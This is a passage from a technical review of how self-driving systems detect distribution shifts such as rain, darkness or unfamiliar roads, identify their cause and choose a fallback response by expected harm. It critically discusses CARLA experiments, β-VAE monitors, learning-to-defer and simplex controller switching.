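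Gerstenecker and colleagues also found that in unfamiliar situations the models usually kept following the lane instead of stopping or waiting. On the fully blocked road, one model detected a vehicle in its path and still planned to drive at full speed. So engineers cannot assume that a learned driving model will drive more cautiously on its own when conditions change.

CARLA is a simulator, and the routes deliberately test rare situations, so the results are better evidence of which changes make these models fail than of how often a car would crash on a real road.

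### The case for better training instead of special responses

If better training made a policy robust to every shift, the car would not need to identify causes or choose between fallbacks, and it would be ready for combinations of shifts that nobody had listed. There is evidence that policies can be made more robust. Across all shifted settings, Mallak and Maalouf measured 40% success for a standard image network trained from scratch, 57% for a transformer (a newer design) and 88.5% for a transformer with BLIP-2 features.

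Mallak, Aasi and colleagues (2026), in *See Less, Drive Better*, improved on such features by hiding a random share of the image patches from the policy in every frame, to discourage it from relying on accidental details. They report an average gain of 6.2% under shift, with a maximum of 20.4%, and a system that runs 2.4 times faster. The same policy drove a real car on a rural road and in a parking garage without further tuning, but two sites are little evidence of robustness on public roads.

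Other methods gave similar results. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that pretrained driving policies did about as well in unseen scenes as in familiar ones, while two simpler baselines got much worse. *RoCA* (2025) describes a training method that made a driving model more robust than its baseline in a new city, without any data from that city. Wider training data can also help. When Mallak and Maalouf added rural night driving to the BLIP-2 policy's training data, its success rate in dry daytime city driving rose from 60.6% to 70.1%.

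Some of the claimed gains from training data are less secure. Mallak and Maalouf report a gain of 11.8 points from increasing the number of recordings from 5 to 14, but the 5 came from spring and the 14 from summer. With summer recordings in both cases, the gain is 4.8 points. They also recommend training in snow for robustness to single changes, because a snow-trained policy reached 98% under such changes. But only one setting in their published list of BLIP-2 tests differs from that training environment by a single factor. It has the same kind of snowy road with an animal instead of a car, so the 98% may show little more than robustness to animals.

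Speed is another obstacle. The BLIP-2 policy took about 2.4 seconds per decision, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 33 metres. Even if the policy ran 2.4 times faster, the car would travel about 14 metres per decision. Features from DINO, a smaller pretrained model, gave 84% success at about 40 milliseconds per decision, so this objection is specific to BLIP-2.

Some failures do not come from perception. PlanT 2.0, one of the models that Gerstenecker and colleagues tested, receives the exact positions of objects from the simulator, yet its combined score fell by 25%, more than that of any other model. At construction sites it had learned to react to the cones, and when the researchers removed the cones and left the large warning sign, its score fell from 100 to 0. Better image features could not have helped, because the model already had the objects' exact positions, but more varied training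 might have. SimLingo's score fell by 23% despite its pretraining on images and text, compared with about 15% and 17% for the two other strong models that drive from sensor data.

A hand-written controller with the same exact information as PlanT lost less than 2%. This shows that the situations were solvable, and that explicit rules can cover a known hazard that a learned model handles badly. The comparison is not a fair test of rules against learning, because Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended the controller to handle these scenarios.

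Better training changes which shifts need a special response. About four-fifths of the BLIP-2 policy's failures across its 15 shifted settings occurred in the six city settings. Night and snow on rural roads, which had severely impaired the weaker policy in 2023, accounted for few of them. A car with this policy would have little reason to hand over control at nightfall in the country but a strong reason to respond when it enters a city, so it would still need to identify which condition had changed.

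## Finding out which condition has changed

The most direct way to learn that it is raining is to measure the rain. Many cars already have a rain sensor, which shines infrared light into the windscreen and measures how much comes back, because water on the outside lets some of the light escape. An alarm from such a sensor comes with its cause attached. The same is true of several other checks that do not depend on interpreting the camera image:

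| Direct check | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rain sensor | Water on the windscreen | A road that is still wet after the rain stops |
| Grip estimate | Wheel slip when the car brakes or accelerates | Ice further ahead, or lost grip while the car cruises gently |
| Weather feed | Conditions over an area, some minutes ago | A local shower or a patch of fog |
| Map position | Road type, country and local rules | New roads, roadworks and errors in the map |
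| Clock and position | Height of the sun | Heavy cloud, shade and unlit streets |

The right check depends on the hazard. The 2022 advice to drive more conservatively in rain was about lost grip, which a rain sensor does not measure. A grip estimate does, but only for the road under the wheels, so the rain sensor would serve as an early warning and the grip estimate as confirmation. For the other half of that example, a satellite position and a map are enough to tell that the car has left town, without any image analysis.

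### How often a check works

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, give another reason to value direct checks: engineers can estimate how often they work. An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough. In their example, a car component recognises stop signs on public streets in Germany, and it may miss a sign without warning in at most 0.2% of cases. Nobody can test the component on everything it might meet elsewhere. They therefore assume that outside its intended scope it misses every sign, unless some other check catches the problem. Leaving out failures that the component flags itself, the argument has to show that

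$$p_{\text{miss}}\,(1-p_{\text{out}}) + p_{\text{out}}\,(1-d) \le 0.002$$

Here $p_{\text{miss}}$ is the rate of missed signs within the scope, $p_{\text{out}}$ is the chance that the car is outside the scope, and $d$ is the share of out-of-scope cases that a check catches. If $p_{\text{out}}$ is 0.0005 and there is no check, $p_{\text{miss}}$ must stay below about 0.0015. If half of the out-of-scope cases are trips outside Germany, and the car's satellite position reveals 99% of those, then $d$ is 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495, and the limit on $p_{\text{miss}}$ rises to about 0.00175. Kläs and colleagues assumed the 50% and the 99% for illustration, but they argue that engineers can estimate such figures from data and expert opinion.

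Kläs and colleagues see no reasonable way to justify a value of $d$ for a general out-of-scope detector. Estimating its detection rate would require a representative sample of the cases it should catch. Engineers can collect such a sample for "outside Germany" or "raining". For instance, if a rain sensor detected rain on each of 300 representative wet trips, they could claim a detection rate of at least 99% with 95% confidence. No such sample exists for "anything outside the scope". Engineers can still measure a general detector's false alarms on ordinary driving and compare detectors on particular datasets. Kläs and colleagues recommend using general detectors as a last line of defence, without counting on them in the calculation.

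The contrast is real but less sharp than the example suggests. The 99% can come from tests of the satellite receiver, while the 50% requires an estimate of everything else that could take the car out of scope, including changes nobody foresaw. Fleet records can show how often cars cross the border, so a direct check gives a firm figure for the condition it covers, but the size of the remaining risk is still a matter of judgement.

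### One network with an alarm for each factor

Some conditions, such as unusually dense traffic or unfamiliar roadside clutter, have no simple sensor, and even a good rain sensor does not measure how rain changes the camera image. Researchers have therefore tried to use the image itself to identify which condition has changed. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Multi-Label Datasets using Latent Space of β-VAE*, Sundar, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2020) trained a separate network for each of three conditions (time of day, traffic and pedestrians) on nuScenes, a dataset of real drives. The time-of-day network learned from 1,000 daytime images and had to raise an alarm at night. The traffic and pedestrian networks were both trained on the same quiet, empty streets and tested on the same busy streets full of pedestrians. Either network could have responded to either condition, so the test cannot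 show that they told the two apart.

Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems*, replaced this chain with a single network that supports one general alarm and one alarm per factor. The network is a β-variational autoencoder, which has two halves. An encoder compresses an image $x$ into a short list of numbers $z$, the latent variables, and a decoder tries to rebuild the image from them. For each latent variable, the encoder outputs a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ instead of a single value. Training minimises the loss

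$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z\mid x)}\big[\log p_\theta(x\mid z)\big] + \beta\, D_{KL}\big(q_\phi(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term is large when the decoder, $p_\theta$, rebuilds the image badly. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the encoder's distribution $q_\phi$ lies from a reference distribution $p(z)$, here a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For a single latent variable the divergence is $\tfrac12(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\ln\sigma^2)$, which is zero when the two distributions match. $\beta$ sets the weight of this second term. A value above 1 increases the penalty for storing information, which tends to make the network use separate latent variables for separate factors. Researchers call this separation disentanglement.

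Ramakrishna and colleagues chose $\beta$ and the number of latent variables by searching for the largest mutual information gap. This gap is how much more information the best latent variable carries about a factor than the second best does, as a fraction of the total information in the factor. The best setting, with 30 latent variables and a $\beta$ of 1.4, had a gap of only 0.0018 on a scale from 0 to 1, so by this measure the factors were barely separated. Detection was also sensitive to the settings. With 40 latent variables and a $\beta$ of 1.5, the detection score for the harder of the two factors fell from 96% to 35%.

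The next step is to find which latent variables respond to which factor. For rain, Ramakrishna and colleagues took three simulated scenes that differed mainly in how hard it was raining. They measured how much each latent variable's KL divergence changed from one frame to the next, averaged this over each scene, and looked for the variable whose average varied most between scenes. They did the same for brightness. One variable varied most for rain and another for brightness, and the factor alarms use these two. The general alarm uses a set of five variables that includes both. The separation was again imperfect, because the rain variable scored 0.09 on the rain scenes and 0.07 on the brightness scenes.

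In use, the car gives every new frame a score $\alpha_t$, the average KL divergence of the relevant variables. It then compares this score with those of 2,000 calibration images $C$, which come from the same conditions as the training data but play no part in training. The result is a p-value, the share of calibration images that look at least as unusual:

$$p_t = \frac{|\{\alpha \in C : \alpha \ge \alpha_t\}|}{|C|}$$

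If only 20 of the 2,000 calibration images score as high as the new frame, its p-value is 0.01. A single odd frame is weak evidence, so the method combines the last 20 p-values into a quantity called a martingale:

$$M_t = \int_0^1 \prod_{i=t-19}^{t} \varepsilon\, p_i^{\varepsilon-1}\, d\varepsilon$$

The integral averages over $\varepsilon$, so that nobody has to choose a value for it. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the product by 5, while an ordinary p-value of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.7. The martingale therefore becomes large only when most recent frames look unusual. Finally, a running sum adds up the evidence:

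$$S_{t+1} = \max(0,\; S_t + \log M_t - \omega)$$

The alarm sounds when $S$ passes a threshold $\tau$. Subtracting $\omega$ at every step lets $S$ fall back to zero after a brief disturbance. The general alarm used $\omega = 14$ and $\tau = 100$, and the factor alarms used $\omega = 18$ and $\tau = 130$.

The martingale relies on the assumption that the order of the images carries no information, which is false for video. Ramakrishna and colleagues treat the assumption as acceptable within a window of 20 frames and set the thresholds by trial and error. The method therefore has no guaranteed limit on false alarms.

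### Five simulated scenes

Ramakrishna and colleagues tested the system on five scenes in CARLA. In training, rain and brightness had stayed between 0% and 50% of the simulator's range. In four of the test scenes, something left the training range two seconds after the start:

| Scene | Change | General alarm | Rain alarm | Brightness alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Nothing leaves the training range | No | No | No |
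| Heavy rain | Rain rises from 40% to 60% | Yes | Yes | No |
| High brightness | Brightness rises from 25% to 60% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Both | Rain rises from 50% to 75%, brightness from 40% to 60% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New road | Unfamiliar road segment with new buildings and traffic lights | Yes | No | No |

The system had no alarm for road type. On the new road, neither the rain alarm nor the brightness alarm sounded, so Ramakrishna and colleagues concluded that something else had changed. For comparison, they built chains of simpler classifiers, one trained on images with varying rain and one on images with varying brightness. On the new road, these chains wrongly indicated changes in rain and brightness, because each classifier had learned what its training images looked like and flagged anything unusual.

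The pattern in the table was less reliable over repeated runs. Across 20 runs on the new road, Ramakrishna and colleagues report a precision of 46% for recognising that rain and brightness were not to blame, compared with roughly 1% for the chains. Precision normally means the share of alarms that are correct, and recall the share of real cases that the alarm catches. They describe both terms in the usual way but swap the formulas, so it is unclear which of the two the 46% measures. On either reading, the system got a large share of the new-road cases wrong. The swap does not affect their F1 score of 97% for the general alarm, because F1 stays the same when precision and recall change places.

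In the experiment, the system identified the cause but did not use it to choose a response. Every general alarm switched the steering from the learned network to CARLA's built-in autopilot. That autopilot steers with information taken directly from the simulator rather than from the camera, and no real car has such a fallback. The car also drove at a constant 0.5 metres a second, well below walking pace. These runs therefore give no evidence that knowing the cause makes a car safer. Ramakrishna and colleagues suggest using the cause to choose a response, such as switching to a controller based on radar or lidar when rain degrades the camera image, or reducing autonomy in dense traffic.

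The low speed also makes the delay from accumulating evidence look less serious. The general alarm sounded on average 12.6 frames after a change and the factor alarms after 11.5, which are both close to one second at 13 frames a second. The test car moved half a metre in that time, but a car at 50 km/h would travel about 13 metres. Each frame took 74 milliseconds to process on a single processor core, just within the 77 milliseconds between frames. Using all 30 latent variables instead of the selected five would have taken about 400 milliseconds per frame.

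Detection was slower in a small test on real photographs. Ramakrishna and colleagues trained the system on streets with both traffic and pedestrians, then showed it 70 images from a street where pedestrians were mostly absent. The general alarm missed the first five images and the pedestrian alarm missed the first nine. The dataset has two images a second, so the pedestrian alarm took about four and a half seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels more than 60 metres. The shift was also harmless, because a street with few pedestrians is usually easier to drive.

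### Assigning each factor its own variable

Rahiminasab and colleagues, two of whom were also on the 2021 team, addressed a weakness in the 2021 method. The 2021 team trained the network first and then looked for a latent variable that happened to respond to rain. In the 2022 method, the researchers assign rain to number 3 of 30 latent variables and the type of town to number 6 before training. They then train the network to follow those assignments.

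The training data fall into four groups, or partitions: rural roads in light rain, rural roads in moderate rain, and highways in each kind of rain. Some pairs of partitions differ only in rain and others only in town. The network does not need a label for every value of a factor, only the knowledge of which partitions differ in what. Two rules apply to each factor:

- Adaptation: when only the rain changes, the distribution of variable 3 must change too.
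- Isolation: when only the rain changes, the distributions of all the other variables must stay the same.

The same rules apply to town and variable 6. Rahiminasab and colleagues write them in a fuzzy logic, in which a rule can be partly true, with a value between 0 and 1. This lets training make progress even when full separation is impossible. The loss averages the rules with the two usual autoencoder terms, one for rebuilding the image ($R$) and one for staying near the reference distribution ($G$):

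$$\text{Loss} = \tfrac{1}{6}\big(R + G + A_{\text{rain}} + I_{\text{rain}} + A_{\text{town}} + I_{\text{town}}\big)$$

$A$ and $I$ stand for violations of the adaptation and isolation rules. After training, the method groups the calibration images into two clusters along each chosen variable, one for each familiar value. A new image that probably belongs to neither rain cluster is OOD with respect to rain. The same test applies to the town variable.

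Rahiminasab and colleagues used heavy rain, dry weather and a third, urban town as the unfamiliar conditions. They reported the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image is scored as more unusual than a randomly chosen familiar one. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | AUROC, rain | AUROC, town |
|---|---|---|
| Logic-based autoencoder (2022) | 0.98 | 0.89 |
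| β-variational autoencoder (2021) | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Two earlier methods that learn from pairs or groups of images | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

The 0.25 is worse than guessing, so the 2021 method tended to rate the unfamiliar town as more familiar than the others. Its search after training had picked the same latent variable for both rain and town. However, the comparison does not show how the two methods would perform on the road. The two pair-based methods were not designed to identify causes. The images also came from shuffled samples, so the 2021 method probably could not benefit from accumulating evidence over successive frames.

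A variable can tell two familiar conditions apart perfectly and still fail to recognise a third, so engineers need to test each alarm on conditions that the network has never seen. In the 2022 network, the town variable carried 0.69 units of information about the town, and the next best variable carried 0.02. With two equally common towns, a variable can carry at most the natural logarithm of 2, or 0.69, so the separation was essentially complete. But one of the pair-based methods also reached 0.69 for town, and it still scored about 0.5 on the unfamiliar town.

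The 0.98 for rain is uncertain because it is unclear which test images counted as unfamiliar. Rahiminasab and colleagues took 324 images from each of the four training partitions and 162 from each of the eight others, and they report equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images. That is true only if all eight other partitions count as unfamiliar, but two of them show the new town in light or moderate rain, which is familiar rain. If those images counted as unfamiliar, a rain alarm that correctly treated them as normal could have scored at most about 0.88. A score of 0.98 would then mean that the alarm also responded to the new town, which the isolation rule should prevent. If they counted as familiar, the 0.98 does measure how well the alarm detects unfamiliar rain, but the test was not balanced. The town test does not have this problem, so its 0.89 is more dependable.

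Rahiminasab and colleagues report that the trained model takes up only 12.3 MB of memory, but they give no time per image.

### Larger vision models

Vision foundation models have learned from much larger and more varied image collections than engineers give autoencoders, so they may represent weather and objects better. In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) used four of these models to turn each street image into a list of numbers. The researchers then modelled how those numbers were distributed in the training data and treated an image as unfamiliar if its numbers fell in a sparse region.

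Their threshold let 95% of familiar images pass without an alarm. The strongest combination used Grounding DINO, a model that others had built to find objects from text descriptions. At that threshold, it wrongly passed the following shares of unfamiliar images as normal:

| Condition | Share passed as normal |
|---|---|
| Artificial rain, with drops on the lens | 2% or less |
| Real rain | 35% |
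| Light artificial fog | 36% |
| Dense artificial fog | 0% |
| Real fog, night and snow | 2–8% |

The two rain results show why a detection rate from one dataset may not hold on the road. Keser and colleagues point out that the artificial images have visible drops on the lens, while the real ones show only a wet environment. This supports the assurance paper's argument about general detectors and gives reason for caution about rain alarms that have worked only in CARLA. Still, the figures show that engineers can estimate a general detector's performance for one listed condition at a time if they have representative images of it.

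Such a detector gives a single score that does not identify the cause of the shift. So does the 2026 method by De Vita and colleagues, which monitors the part of the car that predicts other vehicles' movements. It trains an extra network to forecast the second half of a vehicle's observed path from the first half. The alarm score is the size of the gradient of the forecasting error, which indicates how strongly the network's internal values would have to change to fit the vehicle's actual path. On the Shifts dataset, the method reached an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.57 for the best earlier method. The test counted both unseen cities and unseen weather as shifted, so the AUROC does not show which of the two the method recognises.

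Alarms on different parts of a car could still narrow down the cause. If the movement alarm sounds but the camera alarm doesn't, other road users are probably behaving unusually in an ordinary-looking scene. This would be weak evidence, though, because the movement alarm has an AUROC of 0.71 and would often be wrong.

Engineers could name a cause more directly by using models that relate images to text. Grounding DINO and CLIP, another of the four models, can do this, although Keser and colleagues used only the parts that process images. Engineers could compare a camera image with phrases such as "a flooded road" or "a dirty lens", or ask a vision-language model, which takes in images and produces text, to describe what has changed. Neither approach needs a separate network for each factor, and the vision-language model's description could include a hazard that nobody had listed.

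Driving tests of BLIP-2 and SimLingo give reason for caution about relying on such descriptions. BLIP-2 was slow even when it only supplied image features. When pedestrians walked in its lane, SimLingo often described vehicles that were not there, so a fluent description can be wrong when the car needs it. A slow model could still help with conditions that last for minutes, such as snow or roadworks, if a faster alarm detected sudden ones.

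### Factors that change together

All the autoencoder methods work best when factors vary independently, but on real roads they often do not. Rain usually comes with dark skies, and traffic thins out at night. Sundar and colleagues warned that the factors in a real dataset may not be independent, in which case full disentanglement is impossible. If nearly all the rainy training images are also dark, a network may not learn to represent rain and darkness separately, and its rain alarm may go off at dusk even when it is dry.

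Ramakrishna and colleagues propose that when one latent variable responds to two correlated factors, the car should attribute the shift to both. This claims no more than the image supports, but it can leave the car with two candidate responses. A simple direct check may settle which factor changed. In the dusk example, a clock shows that the sun has set and a dry rain sensor makes rain unlikely. Where no such check exists, engineers can look for pairs of scenes that differ in only one factor, as the isolation rule requires. Such pairs are easy to get in a simulator, but Ramakrishna and colleagues had difficulty finding them in real driving data, where the labels were coarse and the recordings had gaps.

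Confusing the factors only matters if they require different responses. A car that slows down equally for heavy rain and wet snow loses little by confusing them, but it does need to tell rain from a dirty lens. The timing of a shift can help, because a splash of mud appears from one frame to the next, while rain usually builds up over many. The 2021 system also compared each frame with the ones just before it and detected sudden changes in brightness within about 11 frames.

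When several listed factors change at once, separate alarms have an advantage over a single classifier that must pick one answer, because ten alarms can report 1,024 combinations without being trained on each. This worked for one combination in CARLA, the "both" scene, where rain and brightness each moved well beyond the training range. That result does not show whether a strong shift in one factor could hide a mild shift in the other.

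Each added alarm also increases the chance of identifying the wrong cause. The nuScenes dataset has 38 scene labels, and Ramakrishna and colleagues estimate that a single network could cover them all with about 11 GB of memory, against 137 GB for a chain of separate networks. But if each of 38 alarms had a 1% chance of sounding falsely on a given trip, and their errors were independent, at least one would sound falsely on about 32% of trips.

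Even correct alarms identify only what is unusual about the input, which may not be what endangers the car. If rain and brightness are both outside the training range and the steering goes wrong, the cause could be either one alone or only the combination. Simulator tests that vary one factor at a time can help settle this in advance, but the car cannot repeat them on the road.

### Causes nobody listed

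The new-road scene suggests a simple rule for unlisted causes. If the general alarm sounds and no factor alarm does, the cause is "something else". The rule works only if every factor alarm stays silent when its own factor is normal, which the classifier chains failed to do. Direct checks suit this rule because they respond to little besides the factor they measure. New buildings, for example, cannot set off a rain sensor. If the windscreen is dry, the map shows a familiar road type and the sun is high, there are far fewer possible explanations for a general alarm, although a broken sensor would mislead the car.

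A result of "something else" is still useful. It means that none of the responses prepared for the listed factors clearly applies, so the car should not choose a remedy for rain just because that is the only one it has. The car still cannot tell from this result whether the cause is a harmless new billboard or an overturned truck.

The rule fails when a listed and an unlisted factor change together. In heavy rain on an unfamiliar road, both the general alarm and the rain alarm would sound, and the car would attribute the change to the rain. It might then slow down for the wet surface but continue along a road whose hazards nobody had analysed. None of the five CARLA scenes combined a new road with heavy rain, so the 2021 results do not show how often this would happen. The 2022 test images included the unfamiliar town in heavy rain, but Rahiminasab and colleagues do not report a separate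 result for them.

One remedy would be to compare a rainy image with other rainy images instead of the whole training set. If it still looked unusual, rain could not be the full explanation. This requires calibration images from heavy rain, but those are easier to collect than training data for a driving model because they need no record of the correct steering. A monitor could therefore be calibrated for conditions that the driving model has never learned to handle.

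## Choosing the response with the least expected harm

A car seldom knows the cause of an alarm for certain, and each response open to it carries some risk. Decision theory has a standard way to combine these two facts. For each response, the car takes the harm it would do under each possible cause, weights that harm by the probability of the cause and adds up the results. It then picks the response with the lowest total:

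$$a^* = \arg\min_{a} \sum_{c} P(c \mid e)\, H(a, c)$$

Here $a$ is a response, $c$ is a cause, $e$ is the evidence from alarms and direct checks, and $H(a,c)$ is the expected harm of response $a$ when $c$ is the true cause. This harm must include any expected during the transition, such as in the seconds when a driver looks up and takes the wheel. Otherwise, the rule would compare a model that is driving poorly with a driver already in control, and would choose handovers too often.

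The car's monitors supply the probabilities, which change from moment to moment. Engineers have to supply most of the harm figures, which they can estimate from simulation, track tests and crash records and store in the car as a table. Hodge and colleagues want developers to define immediate actions for monitor alerts as part of deployment, and such a table is one way to do that.

### A worked example

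The figures below are invented and show expected crashes per million alarms. In this example, rain alone causes 70% of the alarms, and rural roads alone cause the other 30%.

| Response | Rain | Rural road | Average over all alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue as before | 50 | 80 | 59 |
| Conservative driving model | 15 | 60 | 28.5 |
| Hand over to the driver | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Stop | 25 | 40 | 29.5 |

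The conservative model is the best choice, by a small margin, for a car that cannot distinguish the causes, with an average of 28.5 crashes per million alarms. A car that always identifies the cause correctly uses the conservative model in rain and hands control to the driver on rural roads, as Rahiminasab and colleagues advise. This lowers the average to 0.7 × 15 + 0.3 × 30 = 19.5 crashes per million alarms, nine fewer than when the car cannot distinguish the causes.

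Suppose instead that the car identifies each cause correctly 90% of the time. It then sometimes hands over in rain and sometimes uses the conservative model on a rural road:

$$0.7\,(0.9 \times 15 + 0.1 \times 30) + 0.3\,(0.9 \times 30 + 0.1 \times 60) = 21.45$$

This keeps more than three-quarters of the benefit. For an accuracy of $q$, the same sum comes to $39 - 19.5q$, which equals 28.5 when $q$ is about 0.54. Below that accuracy, a car that always acts on its identification does worse than one that always uses the conservative model. A car that applies the full rule avoids this because it weighs the identification against how common rain is and disregards an identification too weak to change the choice.

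The break-even accuracy depends on the mix of causes. If rain causes 90% of alarms, the conservative model alone averages 19.5, and the system must identify the cause correctly 82% of the time to improve on that. Engineers also need the accuracy for each cause separately, because overall accuracy can mislead. In the original example, a system that always identifies the cause as rain is right for 70% of alarms but prevents no crashes.

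The example also leaves out false alarms, which made up 84% of all alarms in the earlier calculation for rare shifts. The rule can include them by treating "nothing has changed" as one more cause. Suppose that in this case continuing leads to 2 crashes per million alarms, using the conservative model to 4, handing over to the driver to 15 and stopping to 20. If 84% of alarms are false and the rest divide as before, the averages are about 8 for the conservative model, 11 for continuing, 17 for handing over and 22 for stopping. The conservative model is now clearly the safest choice, and the car would need good evidence of a rural road before handing over.

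### When the best response changes

The 2022 advice holds for the original figures, but changing a single figure can overturn it:

| Change | Best in rain | Best on a rural road | Best single response | Average if the cause is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Conservative model (15) | Driver (30) | Conservative model (28.5) | 19.5 |
| An attentive driver in rain: 10 instead of 30 | Driver (10) | Driver (30) | Driver (16) | 16 |
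| An absent driver on the rural road: 90 instead of 30 | Conservative model (15) | Stop (40) | Conservative model (28.5) | 22.5 |
| Rain that also blinds the conservative model: 45 instead of 15 | Stop (25) | Driver (30) | Stop (29.5) | 26.5 |

If the driver is attentive, knowing the cause prevents no crashes, because handing over control to the driver is the best response to both rain and road type. A camera that checks whether the driver is watching the road would then be more useful than a network that identifies which of the two caused the alarm. If the conservative model also fails in rain, perhaps because both models use the same camera, knowing the cause prevents only three crashes per million alarms.

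All three changes concern the driver or the fallback, so the car needs a separate set of harm figures for each state of both.

### Reject options and learning to defer

The simplest version of the rule covers the reject option, where a classifier may decline to answer, and is much older than automated driving. If a wrong answer costs 1 and declining costs $c$, answering costs $1-p$ on average, where $p$ is the probability that its best answer is right. It should therefore decline when

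$$p \le 1 - c$$

*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) presents this formula as Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who published *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* in 1970. If declining is a tenth as harmful as an error, the classifier should answer only when it is more than 90% sure.

Chow's rule puts a price on declining without asking who deals with the rejected case. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, replace the price with the performance of the person who takes over. The system defers when the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right about that particular input. They also allow an added cost for asking, $k$, which changes the condition to

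$$p \le P(\text{expert is right} \mid x) - k$$

The harm added by a handover, $k$, can reverse the decision. Suppose that a model is right 92% of the time and a driver 95% of the time. If the handover does as much harm as five extra errors in 100 cases, the model should keep control, because 92 is more than 95 − 5. If $k$ were zero, the driver should take over. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) uses a similar cost function, which combines the expert's errors with a constant.

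The driving rule extends deferral to several fallbacks and counts harm instead of wrong answers. The title of *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) indicates that research on deferral has also moved beyond a single, always-available expert. Unlike a classifier, which can usually treat each image separately, a car makes choices that affect the situations it meets next.

Mozannar and Sontag also argue against training the model first and adding the deferral rule afterwards. In their example, an expert handles the larger of two groups of cases perfectly, and the model is too simple to fit both groups. If the model is trained alone on all the cases, it probably does badly on both groups. Training it together with the deferral rule lets it specialize in the smaller group and leave the rest to the expert. Engineers could likewise train a driving model mainly for conditions that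 its fallbacks handle badly. That would be risky if the fallback were a driver who might be asleep, because the model would be weakest in the conditions where it relied on that driver.

All these rules need good probabilities, which are hard to get under distribution shift. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, separate two reasons for a model to decline to predict. In ambiguity rejection, the model cannot recover the right answer in some region, for instance because the input lacks the necessary information. In novelty rejection, the input is OOD. A model's own confidence can help with ambiguity, but, as Varshney warned, it is unreliable on unfamiliar inputs. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that Chow assumed the probabilities were fully known, and cites work by Fumera and others in which his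 rule did badly when the estimates were far off. This favours taking the probability of rain from a rain sensor or a separate monitor rather than from the confidence of a model that the rain may have disturbed.

### Estimating risk while the car drives

A stored table cannot cover every mix of weather, traffic and sensor faults. *ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna et al., 2021) instead calculates the risk during the drive. It starts from a bow-tie diagram, which engineers draw during hazard analysis. The diagram shows threats on the left, the moment when control is lost in the middle, and consequences on the right. Barriers between them can stop one event from leading to the next.

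In their driving example, the threats are pedestrians crossing and vehicles in the car's path. The learned controller is the barrier that should slow the car in time. If it fails, an automatic emergency brake that uses radar is the last barrier before a collision. The expected number of collisions per minute is

$$\lambda = \big[r_1(1-b_1) + r_2(1-b_2)\big](1-b_3)$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rates of the two threats, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the chances that the learned controller copes with each, and $b_3$ is the chance that the emergency brake works. Suppose that the car meets one threat a minute, the controller copes with 80% of them and the brake prevents half of the remaining collisions. The rate is then 0.1 per minute. If heavy rain cuts these chances to 60% and 30%, the rate rises to 0.28.

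Hartsell and colleagues ran simulated scenes in CARLA to estimate how the real values change with rain, blurred or blocked cameras, and the output of an OOD monitor. If the car's state is uncertain, the method averages over the possible states, weighted by their probability, just as the decision rule averages over causes.

In 608 simulated runs, the changing estimate fitted the collisions clearly better than a fixed rate, even though the fixed rate was set to the true average, which nobody would know in advance. The estimate was too high in the most dangerous scenes, where it exceeded one collision a minute. The true average was 0.83 collisions a minute, which gives a 56% chance of at least one collision in any minute. The test therefore shows that the method can rank very dangerous conditions, but it is weak evidence of how the method would perform for cars that crash once in many thousands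 of hours.

The risk calculation took only 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors that supplied its inputs raised the time per decision from 24 to 217 milliseconds. A car at 50 km/h travels three metres in 217 milliseconds.

ReSonAte estimates the risk of the system as it is currently running, but the decision rule needs an estimate for each possible response. Hartsell and colleagues left using it to switch controllers for future work, though their test on a simulated underwater vehicle may show how this could work. The estimated chance of a collision rose to 25% when a thruster lost power, then fell to 15% after the vehicle redistributed the load among its thrusters.

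In *Dynamic Simplex*, Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2023) used predicted risk to choose between two controllers. They built on the simplex architecture, which pairs a high-performance controller with a safer one and adds a component that decides when to switch. They trained a neural network on 111,800 simulations with each controller to predict that controller's speed and likelihood of a collision, given the road, weather, traffic and sensor faults. The car switches to the safer controller when that controller has the higher score, calculated as predicted speed minus predicted collision likelihood.

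They tested five arrangements on four tracks in CARLA, with 30 runs on each. The number of runs in which the car failed to finish, out of 120, was as follows:

| Arrangement | No camera fault | Centre camera blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Learned controller only | 32 | 72 |
| Safety controller only | 30 | 30 |
| Switch to the safety controller and stay there | 31 | 31 |
| Switch both ways, using the current score | 3 | 33 |
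| Switch both ways, planning ahead before switching back | 1 | 6 |

The averages don't show how sharply results differed between tracks. With no camera fault, the learned controller never finished the downtown track, while the safety controller always did. On the suburban track, the safety controller failed all 30 times and the learned one only once. The one-way arrangement, which Luo and colleagues describe as the safest of the simplex designs, also failed every run there. A label such as "safety controller" therefore can't replace an estimate of the harm expected where the car is driving.

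These results are the best evidence here that comparing predicted risk can help, but the conditions were favourable. The network had learned from drives on the same 50 road segments that made up the test tracks, so its predictions were probably better than they would be on a new road. The safety controller also received some information directly from the simulator. The score rewards speed, so it doesn't measure harm alone. Delay matters, but engineers have to decide how much collision risk to accept for a faster trip, and Luo and colleagues tuned that trade-off by hand.

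### The time available

A response helps only if the car can finish it before the hazard arrives:

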